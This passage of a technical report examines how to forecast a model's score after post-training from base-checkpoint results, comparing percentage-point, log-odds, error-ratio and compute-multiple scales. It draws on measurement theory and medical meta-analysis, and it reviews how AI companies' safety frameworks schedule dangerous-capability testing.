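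Within the range studied, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute also widened the gap by a roughly fixed number of points, which was larger for models pre-trained on more tokens (a correlation of 0.84). On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models gained less because they were close to the maximum score. Reports of the gap should therefore include the amount of reinforcement learning the model received.

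Shen and colleagues repeated the analysis on 14 checkpoints from one mathematical pre-training run of a 1-billion-parameter language model, taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Lower pre-training loss again predicted a higher final score, so the pattern isn't confined to chess.

### Longer pre-training and unfinished runs

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained more than 100 models from scratch. Each had a complete training schedule, so these are separate finished models rather than checkpoints of one run. The table shows five models' average scores on two mathematics tests, before and after reinforcement learning. All five had extra pre-training on mathematical text as well as supervised fine-tuning. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

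| Parameters | General pre-training tokens | Before RL | After RL | Difference (points) | Success ratio | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 | 1.49 | 0.47 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 | 1.37 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 | 1.39 | 0.38 |
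| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 | 1.26 | 0.31 |

Gains in points vary slightly less than log-odds shifts across these five models, but the evidence is weak. Four of the models start between 11% and 14%, so the comparison depends mainly on the fifth. One of the two tests has 1,319 problems, so a score near 15% has a standard error of about 1 point, and the gains differ by at most 1.6 points.

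The same models show diminishing returns to pre-training. With majority voting over 16 answers, the smaller model's mathematics score after fine-tuning rose from 8% with 20 billion tokens of general pre-training to about 15% with 80 billion. Increasing to 320 billion added only about 2 points. On four tests outside mathematics, more pre-training eventually lowered scores. Pass@16 after reinforcement learning fell from 65.3% with 80 billion tokens to 64.9% with 160 billion and 62.6% with 320 billion. A forecast that adds a gap to a rising base score would not predict such a decline.

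Qi and colleagues also compared finished models with checkpoints that had seen the same number of tokens in a longer run. They fine-tuned them all in the same way and tested them on easy mathematics problems. The base score is an average over six commonsense and science tests.

| Model | Base score | MATH level 1, pass@16 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at 20 billion tokens | 46.4% | 17.9% |
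| Checkpoint at 20 billion tokens | 46.1% | 11.4% |
| Finished at 40 billion tokens | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion tokens | 49.1% | 9.4% |

The checkpoints' base scores were only 0.3 points lower than those of their finished counterparts, but after fine-tuning the 40-billion-token checkpoint scored about half as much as its counterpart. The usual explanation is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers lower it towards the end of a run, and a checkpoint from the middle has missed that phase. The checkpoints may also have been weaker at mathematics before fine-tuning, which the base tests might not have shown because they contained no competition mathematics.

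This undermines the basic plan of measuring a gap on a finished model and adding it to an unfinished one, because no choice of scale can correct for it. In their mathematical run, Shen and colleagues dealt with it by training a copy of each checkpoint on 5 billion more tokens while lowering the learning rate, before starting post-training. A developer can do the same before measuring a checkpoint's base score, using a small fraction of the full run's compute.

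### Other recipes and single problems

A gap measured with one post-training recipe may not apply to another, even for the same checkpoint. Qi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning added less when the preceding fine-tuning had run for more epochs or used more examples. Without the extra mathematical pre-training, reinforcement learning sometimes lowered scores on measures based on 16 attempts. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the ranking of post-training methods reversed with model size, and that one method left a model below its base score.

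Forecasts for single problems are even less reliable, since *What Will Post-Training Fix?* found only modest agreement between runs on which problems get fixed. Two runs can therefore have similar average gains but fix largely different problems.

### The best scale within one task

Developers mostly need to apply a gap from a strong finished model to a weaker checkpoint, and the published pairs of scores allow a test of this. Each forecast in the next table applies the gap from the strongest model in one of three series to a weaker model in the same series. For the 2×2 cube, the weaker model is above the threshold where reinforcement learning starts to work. The forecasts are calculations from scores that Gupta and colleagues and Qi and colleagues published.

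| Series | Weaker model's start | Difference | Success ratio | Headroom closed | Log-odds | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 cube | 4.7% | 29.5% | 13.7% | 31.8% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| 3×3 cube | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.0% | 20.8% | 15.1% | 18.5% |
| Mathematics | 12.1% | 17.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% | 18.0% |

Forecasts in percentage points are the best in two of the three series, but they miss by 14 points in the third. Log-odds forecasts are never off by more than 3.5 points here, and they were within 4 points in the earlier test on a stronger 2×2 model. The success ratio does nearly as well here, but its forecast in that earlier test was 29 points too high.

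The pattern makes sense given the size of the gains. In the second and third series, reinforcement learning added only about 6 points, so most scales give similar answers. The choice of scale matters a great deal in the first series, where reinforcement learning added up to 25 points.

For checkpoints on a single task, log-odds therefore look like the safest default when post-training has a large effect and scores are below about 70%. This conclusion is limited because two of the three series come from Rubik's Cube tasks, every gap is the gain from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, and the error ratio did better at higher scores in the retrieval experiment. Nobody has yet published a comparable set of scores for one large language model, from base checkpoints to the end of full post-training.

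### Why no common scale fits different tasks

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* compares base models with the scores post-trained models have reached at the same pre-training compute. Using thousands of post-trained models, it estimates a boundary for each of six benchmarks, the score that about 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 56% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH. Base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

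The post-trained scores on MMLU-Pro and MATH are almost equal, but the base score is much lower on MATH. Any scale that preserves the order of scores and applies the same conversion to both tests must therefore give a larger gap on MATH. Only a scale with a separate conversion for each test, such as a benchmark slope or a compute reference curve, could make the gaps equal.

The boundary describes unusually good results, so these gaps are larger than typical ones. The high quantile still leaves out some extremes. For example, the best model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the second best scored 8%. Such an isolated result may come from training on the test questions, although the paper doesn't try to establish the cause.

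Base scores often fell as compute rose when the comparison moved from one model family to another. The boundaries rose much more consistently and followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. Some of this smoothness is expected, since a boundary summarises the best of many models and each base score comes from only one. The drops in base scores are a problem for the compute multiple, because if a reference curve built from several families falls in places, a single score can correspond to several amounts of compute. The boundary's S-shape is not enough to justify using log-odds, because the gap is steady on that scale only if the base scores follow a parallel curve.

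Gaps also go out of date faster on some tasks than on others. The paper estimates that, between the earliest and latest models in its data, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, these are shifts of 6.2 and 1.8. Some of the change comes from better pre-training, so the shifts don't measure post-training alone. Still, a mathematics gap measured two years ago would be a poor guide to current practice.

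In controlled experiments, the gap also depends on the task. After training on mathematics, Qi and colleagues' larger model with 160 billion tokens rose from 22.0% to 27.8% on mathematics, but from 27.9% to 29.6% on the four other tests. The mathematics gain is more than three times as large whether measured in points, in log-odds or as a share of headroom. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

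### Base scores from a different test

A developer can't reliably avoid the problem by using a general knowledge test to predict performance on everything else. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that base models' scores on common knowledge benchmarks correlated only weakly with their instruction-tuned versions' scores on HealthBench, which grades open-ended medical answers.

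A test closer to the final task was more successful. Each question had one answer that met every item on a list of requirements and another that violated a few of them. A base model passed if it gave the better answer a higher probability. Base models' scores on this test correlated above 0.90 with the post-trained scores in four areas, including medicine, law and finance, and creative writing. In a small experiment with reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B overtook the larger Qwen2.5-7B, as their scores on the test had predicted.

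This is good evidence for ranking base models, but it doesn't measure the gap between base and post-trained performance, because the two scores come from different tests. A high correlation also doesn't show how many points post-training will add. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41% on the base-model test, below the 50% expected from choosing between two answers at random, so its log-odds are undefined after the usual correction for guessing. The models in the main comparison ranged from 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, and a correlation over such a wide range could be high even if the test were poor at separating checkpoints of one model.

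Base scores also disagree between tests because some models have seen more material that resembles a particular benchmark. In *Train-before-test harmonizes language model rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it, and the models' rankings then agreed much better across benchmarks. A brief fine-tuning step like this could make checkpoints easier to compare too, but it would change what the base score means, and the finished model's gap would have to be measured from a base score taken after the same step.

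The evidence is against using a single gap for different tasks, whatever its unit. Minerva's compute multiples vary widely, so there is little reason to expect one number to work for every task, though task-specific conversions remain possible in principle. A developer who wants forecasts for mathematics, coding and medical advice needs a finished model's base and post-trained scores on each.

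## Whether equal gaps mean equal gains in capability

In the Rubik's Cube experiments, reinforcement learning multiplied the odds of success by about 4 for 32 different models. This steady gap does not show that all 32 became better at the puzzle by the same amount, unless equal steps in log-odds are also equal steps in ability. A new model's score can test whether the gap is steady in log-odds, but further scores may never settle whether those steps are equal in ability.

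A change of labels in the Rasch model shows why. The model puts the log-odds of a correct answer at θ − *b*, the test taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. Now replace ability with a "strength" φ = *e*^θ, and difficulty with *d* = *e*^*b*:

P(correct) = *e*^θ / (*e*^θ + *e*^*b*) = φ / (φ + *d*)

Both versions predict the same success rate for every model on every question, so no set of answers can favour one over the other. Suppose three models have abilities θ of 0, 1 and 2. The steps between them are equal in θ, but their strengths φ are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second step is 2.7 times as large as the first in φ.

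### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement theory sorts scales by which comparisons they support.

| Scale | Example | What the numbers support | Conversions that preserve this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Who was faster | Any that keeps the order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | How large one difference is compared with another | *y* = *mx* + *c*, with *m* above 0 |
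| Ratio | Time taken to run 100 metres | How many times as large one value is as another | *y* = *mx*, with *m* above 0 |

The places 1, 2 and 3 in a race don't show how much time separated the runners. The winner may have finished a tenth of a second ahead of the second runner and a minute ahead of the third. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is half as large as a rise from 100°C to 120°C, in Fahrenheit as well as Celsius. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is a convention. Ratios are meaningful for times; for example, 20 seconds is twice as long as 10 seconds.

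A success rate is a ratio scale for the share of tasks solved, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that it is roughly an ordinal scale for capability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. The score is an imperfect measure of some skill, and that skill is an imperfect measure of what we care about. Despite both imperfections, scores can still rank people correctly, but they can't measure how much better one person is than another.

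Different claims about post-training require different kinds of scale. "Post-training improved this model" requires only an ordering. "Post-training improved model A more than model B" compares two differences, so it requires an interval scale. "Post-training doubled the model's capability" requires a ratio scale with a true zero. The compute multiple is a ratio scale for compute, but as Lewis points out, ten times the effective compute need not make a model ten times as capable.

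Averaging gaps across tests also requires an interval scale. Suppose post-training raises a model's score on a mathematics test from 50% to 62% and lowers its score on a knowledge test from 95% to 90%. The average gap is +3.5 percentage points but −0.13 in log-odds. Each gap has the same sign on both scales, but whether the model improved on average depends on the scale we choose.

### Why a point has no fixed size

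The choice of tasks determines how much capability a benchmark point represents. Suppose 60 of the 300 problems on a mathematics benchmark can be solved with the same technique. A model that learns this technique gains 20 percentage points. If only 15 of the 300 problems were of this kind, the same model would gain 5. A large gain could therefore come from broad improvement or from one new technique, and readers need to check which problems were solved to tell the difference.

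The value of a gain in success rate also depends on what the model is used for. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where only the last fraction of a percent of reliability matters, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative. Going from 0% to 1% would therefore be valuable only in the second case.

One proposed remedy is to rate models as chess players are rated, by treating each benchmark result as a contest. This gives a real interval scale for the chance of winning. Under the Elo system, a lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance of victory at any level of play. (The strength φ in the relabelled Rasch model is the ratio-scale version. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent.)

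But Lewis shows that the odds of winning may not reflect the size of an advantage. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and both apply for the same jobs. A recruiter who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% or more will choose almost at random. Alice would get far more offers than Bob from the first kind of recruiter and only slightly more from the second, even though their productivity is the same in both cases. A log-odds gap likewise depends on both how much the model has improved and how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones.

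### Where item response models get their intervals

Item response models estimate ability and difficulty together from many results, but Lewis argues that the spacing of their ability scale comes from the link function, which the analyst assumes. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic link counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. With a straight-line link, the second rise would be only 1.7 times as large as the first. Both links fitted Ho and colleagues' scores about equally well, so those data gave little reason to prefer either spacing.

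A capability index that combines benchmarks also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, though the analyst can shift or stretch it. With a logistic link, going from 22% to 37% must represent about the same gain as going from 88% to 94% on any benchmark, whether it tests chess puzzles, science questions or coding. Lewis finds this assumption doubtful in principle and only roughly true in practice.

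Mokken scaling drops the assumption and requires only that success rates rise with ability. It can handle curves of many shapes, but its ability scores only rank the models. At the other extreme, one could select questions that all separate models equally sharply and fit a pure Rasch model. Lewis accepts that this would give a true interval scale, but one that measures the tendency to answer such questions correctly, which may not rise evenly with the underlying skill.

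School testing has faced the same difficulty for decades. To follow children over several years, testers use vertical scaling, which joins easier and harder tests into one long scale. Lewis notes that the differences between children can appear to shrink or grow with age depending on the method, and that there is little evidence to show which method is right. Suppose two pupils score 30 and 40 in one year, and 70 and 85 two years later. The gap between them has grown from 10 to 15 in points, but it has shrunk from 0.29 to 0.19 in natural logarithms of the score. Both scales put the pupils in the same order each year. A claim that a school is closing the gap could therefore depend entirely on the choice of scale, and so could a claim that post-training helps strong checkpoints more than weak ones.

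### Two pictures of the same results

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates with Ho and colleagues' equation, has risen roughly in a straight line, while METR's time horizon has risen exponentially. Lewis argues that these two popular summaries of AI progress are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis.

METR tests each model on its whole set of tasks, so the share of tasks a model completes nearly determines its horizon. Lewis estimates that each additional 6 percentage points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. Post-training that added 12 points on these tasks would roughly quadruple it. The 12-point gain and the quadrupling come from the same test results, so their agreement is not extra evidence of a large gain.

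Treating equal gaps in horizon as equal gains in capability has the odd result that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 counts as more progress than everything before it. The 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, an increase of 426 minutes, which is more than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the step is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in horizons may come from the people METR timed, since the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. That time also depends heavily on the person. On tasks from maintaining METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to provide timings.

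Both measures sped up in 2024, but Lewis suggests this may be because both switched to tests that separate reasoning models more sharply. If so, their agreement is not independent confirmation of the speedup. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the index is designed to adjust for differences in slope and may have done so correctly.

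Replacing every model's index value with its rank removes all information about the sizes of the differences, yet the ranks and the original values have a correlation of about 0.97. Lewis therefore considers the choice of link fairly minor for the broad trend, though it can still change the distance between two similar models. A correlation across the whole range is also weak evidence that a single gap would hold up under a different link, particularly near the floor, where switching links changed the forecast based on METR's gap by as much as 41 points.

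Few commenters directly disagreed with Lewis's post. One wrote that almost everyone who works on these metrics already agrees. Another replied that even temperature is less straightforward than it looks, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists still use such scales by building models that predict a specific outcome and checking them constantly. Predicting a specific outcome is much closer to a developer's task than measuring capability in general.

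### What a forecast needs

A developer who wants to predict a checkpoint's score after post-training doesn't need equal gaps to mean equal gains in capability, because adding δ to ability θ and multiplying strength φ by *e*^δ give identical forecasts. For METR's gap and a checkpoint at 20%, the forecast is 67% on either scale. If the true result is 45%, the forecast was wrong whichever scale is used for ability.

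The same is true of a threshold stated in the test's own score. If a safety policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches 50% on a particular test, the developer only needs to forecast that score accurately. A scale that keeps the gap steady is enough for this, even if its units have no meaning in themselves.

This reply resolves much of the philosophical problem, but the practical problem of finding a scale that transfers remains. Medicine has far more evidence about this than AI research does.

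### The same choice in medicine

Suppose a drug cut the risk of a heart attack from 20% to 10% in a trial, and a doctor is considering it for a patient whose risk without it is 60%. Each measure of the drug's effect predicts a different risk with treatment:

| Measure held constant | Predicted risk with the drug |
|---|---|
| Ratio of the chances of avoiding a heart attack | 55% |
| Difference in risk | 50% |
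| Odds ratio | 40% |
| Ratio of the risks of a heart attack | 30% |

*Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (Deeks, 2002) compared these four measures in 551 systematic reviews, which combine the results of separate trials. Risk differences varied more between trials than risk ratios or odds ratios did, and the two ratios were equally consistent on average. Cochrane also cites Engels and colleagues' (2000) study of 125 meta-analyses as evidence that relative measures are more consistent than absolute ones.

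Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison. The share of variation that sampling error didn't explain was more than one percentage point higher for differences than for ratios in about 40% of meta-analyses, and more than one point lower in only 10 to 15%. They also mention that the earlier evidence has been challenged because statistical tests can be expected to reject a constant difference more often than a constant odds ratio.

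In a second sample of 114 meta-analyses, Deeks found that treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome had the largest absolute benefit where that outcome was most common. This is consistent with a constant ratio between the risks with and without treatment. If we treat post-training as preventing wrong answers, the equivalent is a constant ratio between the error rates of the post-trained and base models. The retrieval experiment fits that pattern, but the cube experiments contradict it, so the average result from medicine is at most a starting assumption.

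Deeks warns against choosing a measure only by how well it fits, because most meta-analyses contain too few trials for that. Cochrane adds that picking whichever measure is most consistent in a given case can make the result look more precise than it is. Both warnings apply to a developer with five pairs of scores. The scale that fits those pairs best will do so partly by luck, so its error on them will understate its error on the next model.

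### A dispute over the odds ratio

In 2020, Doi and colleagues proposed that medicine replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio, mainly because they considered the odds ratio "portable", meaning it doesn't depend on the risk without treatment. As evidence, they pooled 140,620 trials from 14,960 meta-analyses and found no correlation between the odds ratio and that risk.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?*, objected that pooling unrelated treatments could hide a relationship that exists within each one. They calculated the correlation between baseline risk and the odds ratio separately in 40,243 meta-analyses. In nearly half, it was above 0.5 or below −0.5, and it was usually negative, so trials with higher baseline risks tended to have lower odds ratios.

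This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the analysis included meta-analyses with as few as three trials. With three unrelated pairs, the rank correlation is stronger than 0.5 in either direction a third of the time by chance. Noise in the measured baseline risk can also make the correlation negative, as noise in the base model's score can for post-training gaps.

Doi and colleagues (2022), in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk*, reaffirmed their position and recommended converting odds ratios into risk ratios or risk differences only at the end, for interpretation. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, called the case for portability circular, because it assumes a model with a constant odds ratio and then shows that the odds ratio is constant under that model. They concluded from a further analysis of 20,198 meta-analyses that neither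 measure is portable everywhere. The same objection about circularity would apply to anyone who expected a steady log-odds gap only because the Rasch model predicts one.

The two sides also disagree about what a measure of effect should convey. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a risk that rises from 96% to 99.5%, which is an increase of only 3.5 points but an odds ratio of 8.3. That ratio is slightly larger than the one for GPT-4's rise from 5% to 30%. Few users would regard the two gains as equal, unless they were running something like an autopilot and cared mainly that going from 96% to 99.5% makes failures eight times rarer.

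As a way out, Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting the effect at each level of baseline risk. Their method treats the log-odds without and with treatment as a pair of numbers that vary together from trial to trial. In the notation of this report, the expected log-odds after post-training for a model with base log-odds *x* are

μ₁ + *k*(*x* − μ₀), where *k* = ρσ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average log-odds before and after post-training, σ₀ and σ₁ are their standard deviations, and ρ is their correlation. The gap is constant in log-odds only if *k* is 1. If *k* is 0.8, the gap shrinks by 0.2 for each unit increase in base log-odds. The analyst can estimate *k* from the data instead of assuming that the gap is constant, but this takes more than a handful of models.

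Colnet and colleagues proved that for any measure of effect, one can construct a process in which that measure captures the effect of the treatment. A plausible explanation of how post-training works is therefore not enough to establish a scale, because there are such explanations for other scales too. They also argue that the risk difference is the easiest measure to transfer, because the analyst has to adjust only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect. Other measures generally also require adjustment for characteristics that affect the outcome without treatment.

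This seems to conflict with the finding that differences vary the most between trials. But for yes-or-no outcomes, Colnet and colleagues' result holds only for some baseline risks, because a fixed difference would push other risks below 0% or above 100%. When the treatment is beneficial, they consider the ratio of the risks of the bad outcome a natural choice for such outcomes, and this ratio again corresponds to the error ratio.

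### When the threshold is real-world harm

The forecaster's reply fails when a threshold stands for something outside the test. A policy may set its limit at 50% on a biology test for fear that a more capable model could help an untrained person make a pathogen. An accurate forecast of 50% doesn't show whether the danger begins at that score. Lewis makes this criticism of forecasts that extend a trend to a chosen threshold. Even if the extrapolation is sound, its link to the real world depends entirely on where someone placed the threshold.

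Suppose trials with human participants had shown that a model scoring 5% on the test gave no useful help and a model scoring 60% gave a great deal. A developer who set the limit halfway between those scores would choose 33% if measuring in percentage points or 22% if measuring in log-odds. The trials don't support either choice, because nobody has measured how much help a model gives between the two scores. Both choices assume that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in help, and a steady post-training gap can't justify that assumption.

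In software, measured gains and practical effects can be only loosely related. Lewis notes that time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' productivity ranged from −20% to +20%. Coding agents also changed the way many programmers work, with no visible break in the time-horizon trend.

Lewis therefore recommends asking narrower questions and using measures that already have meaning. For example, the risk of cyberattacks can be measured by recorded incidents and insurance premiums, and economic effects by what customers will pay for a better model. Extrapolation isn't always reliable even when the measure is money, a familiar ratio scale. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic's revenue, if it kept growing at its recent rate, would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

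## Turning the gap into a forecast and reporting it

No scale is reliable everywhere, but a developer can still use finished models to forecast a checkpoint's post-trained score, as long as the forecast includes a range. The range has to reflect how much the gap varies between runs, which a developer cannot estimate from METR's single pair of GPT-4 scores.

### From finished runs to a forecast

1. Collect base and post-trained scores from finished models that had a similar post-training recipe and took the same test under the same conditions.
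2. Convert each pair of scores into a gap on the chosen scale, preferably the one that best predicted held-out models.
3. Calculate the mean of the gaps and their standard deviation, which is the spread between runs.
4. Convert the checkpoint's base score to the same scale and add the mean gap. Add and subtract two spreads to get a range.
5. Convert the forecast and both ends of the range back into success rates.
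6. Compare all three with the threshold.

The checkpoint's base score should come from a copy that the developer has trained a little further while lowering the learning rate, as Shen and colleagues did.

In an invented example, six finished models had log-odds shifts of 0.6, 1.0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A checkpoint at 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Adding 1.2 gives −0.19, or 45%, and two standard deviations either side give a range of 27% to 65%. For a checkpoint at 60%, the forecast is 83%, with a range of 69% to 92%. The second range is narrower only because it is closer to 100%.

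The forecast for the first checkpoint is below a threshold of 50%, but this is weak reassurance, because about one run in three would take the checkpoint past 50% if the shifts are normally distributed. Six runs are also too few to measure the standard deviation well. A range of two standard deviations either side of their mean would include a seventh run only about 88% of the time. A true 95% range for this checkpoint would be 21% to 72%.

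During a training run, converting the threshold may be easier than converting every checkpoint. A post-trained score of 50% corresponds to a base score of 23% if the gap is average, and to 12% if the gap is two spreads above average. A cautious developer would therefore begin full testing when the base score reaches 12%. Under METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for AI companies, the company also uses scaling laws to forecast how much training compute would take its models past the thresholds. If tenfold compute adds 0.8 to the log-odds of base models, going from 12% to 23% takes ten times the compute, so full testing would start well before a model with an average gap reached 50%.

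### Sampling error in the checkpoint's score

The ranges so far assume that the developer knows the checkpoint's base score exactly. With *n* tasks and a success rate *p*, the log-odds have a standard error of about

*e* = 1/√( *n* *p*(1−*p*) )

If *s* is the spread between runs, the combined spread is √(*s*² + *e*²). A checkpoint that solves 20 of 100 tasks has an *e* of 0.25, so an *s* of 0.40 gives a combined spread of 0.47.

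| Tasks in the checkpoint's test | Range for a base score of 20% | Range for a base score of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No sampling error | 27% to 65% | 69% to 92% |
| 500 | 27% to 66% | 69% to 92% |
| 100 | 24% to 68% | 67% to 92% |
| 25 | 19% to 75% | 61% to 94% |

Making the test longer than a few hundred tasks hardly narrows the forecast range, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between post-training runs. Choosing finished runs with a more similar recipe would probably help more.

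### The same forecast on other scales

If all six finished models scored 40% before post-training, their shifts would put them between 55% and 80% afterwards. The developer can use the same data to repeat the procedure on other scales.

| Scale | Checkpoint at 20% | Checkpoint at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 45% (27% to 65%) | 83% (69% to 92%) |
| Difference | 48% (31% to 65%) | 88% (71% to 105%) |
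| Error ratio | 59% (29% to 76%) | 80% (65% to 88%) |

With a threshold of 50%, the error ratio and log-odds give opposite forecasts of whether the weaker checkpoint will cross it. Both forecasts are hard to dismiss, because log-odds worked best for large gains from reinforcement learning and the error ratio worked best for retrieval. When two plausible scales disagree about a threshold that matters, the developer should either post-train the checkpoint and measure the result, or assume it will cross the threshold.

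The best scale also depends on what the number is for:

| Purpose | Scale | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users how many more tasks will succeed | Difference in percentage points | Don't apply it to a model with a very different base score |
| Forecasting the score on one benchmark | Log-odds, corrected for floor and ceiling | Check the result against the error ratio |
| Comparing a technique with more pre-training | Compute multiple | Use a reference curve that covers both scores |
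| Forecasting tasks in which every step must succeed | Ratio of the logarithms of the success rates | Group tasks by number of steps |

### When to make no correction

If the base score is at the floor, adding the gap to it does not give a useful forecast. A checkpoint that solves none of 50 tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from zero to about 6%. Starting from 6%, the mean shift of 1.2 gives 17%, and a gap two spreads above average gives 32%, but reinforcement learning might also produce no improvement from such a low score. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* warns that a benchmark may tell a developer little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. It suggests measuring perplexity on scientific or technical text in the meantime. Perplexity is a form of pre-training loss, and it keeps improving while benchmark scores are still at zero.

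A flat reference curve rules out the compute multiple, but the developer can still forecast in log-odds, because that calculation doesn't use the curve.

Forecasting is most dangerous when the post-training recipe is new, because the calculation still gives a plausible answer. Epoch AI describes the case of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early model trained to reason through reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% at the start of that training to 71% after 8,000 steps, a shift of 3.1 in log-odds. A developer who relied on the six invented runs would have forecast 27%, with an upper limit of 45%. The spread between past runs measures only how much results varied under the old recipe. Until the developer has tried the new recipe on at least a few models, they can honestly report only the base score and that the gap is unknown.

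### Safety triggers in effective compute and months

AI companies face a similar problem when they decide how often to test for dangerous capabilities, because a model could cross a threshold between two tests. In their early safety frameworks, the companies limited how much a model could improve before the next test, and they measured much of that improvement in effective compute.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines effective compute in a way that is close to the compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute rises by a factor of *K* when a pre-trained model improves on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with *K* times the training compute. This definition covers only improvements in pre-training, so the policy has a separate trigger for post-training. Anthropic committed to full testing when a model's effective compute had quadrupled or when six months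 of fine-tuning and other elicitation progress had accumulated. It used calendar months because it had no metric for the effect of that progress.

Anthropic previously used a shorter interval. According to *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, the company tested models that reached four times the compute of the last one tested, even during training, and retested its most capable model every three months to account for fine-tuning.

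The other two companies chose different multiples. When OpenAI announced its framework in December 2023, it promised evaluations at every doubling of effective compute during training, according to the announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. In the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. As a safety margin, it planned early warning tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous capability level.

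The invented example shows how these margins compare with ordinary variation in post-training. If tenfold compute adds 0.8 to the log-odds, a fourfold increase adds 0.48 and a sixfold increase adds 0.62. The spread between the six runs was 0.4, equivalent to a 3.2-fold increase in compute, so a sixfold margin would cover a run whose gap was up to about one and a half spreads above average. The average gap of 1.2 is equivalent to a 32-fold increase, so a sixfold margin is far too small for a developer who tests only the base model and makes no correction for the gap.

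A margin can also make up for weak elicitation. Replying to criticism in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged that the company's tests had involved "significant under-elicitation", but argued that its models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was still unlikely to bring them up to those levels. This argument is reasonable when the distance is large, but it weakens with each new model unless the company also measures how much elicitation could add.

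### Which rules still stand

All three companies have since dropped these fixed multiples from their rules for testing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, schedules a Risk Report every three to six months instead. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A footnote still uses compute multiples to define the pace of AI progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup", a year at double the pace would bring a scaleup of about 81-fold. This definition assumes that equal multiples are equal amounts of progress.

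Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. For later versions, it checks checkpoints at the end of a post-training run to see whether their capabilities have materially increased. Because it tests after post-training, Google doesn't need to forecast the current recipe's gap, but it must still allow for later improvements. It therefore sets alert thresholds that should warn it before a model reaches a critical level, and it can test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer too small.

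OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release, along with some internal agents and major updates. OpenAI will also test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest the unreleased model could pose a severe risk, but the framework doesn't explain how to make these forecasts. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained in use and did not depend on legal compute thresholds.

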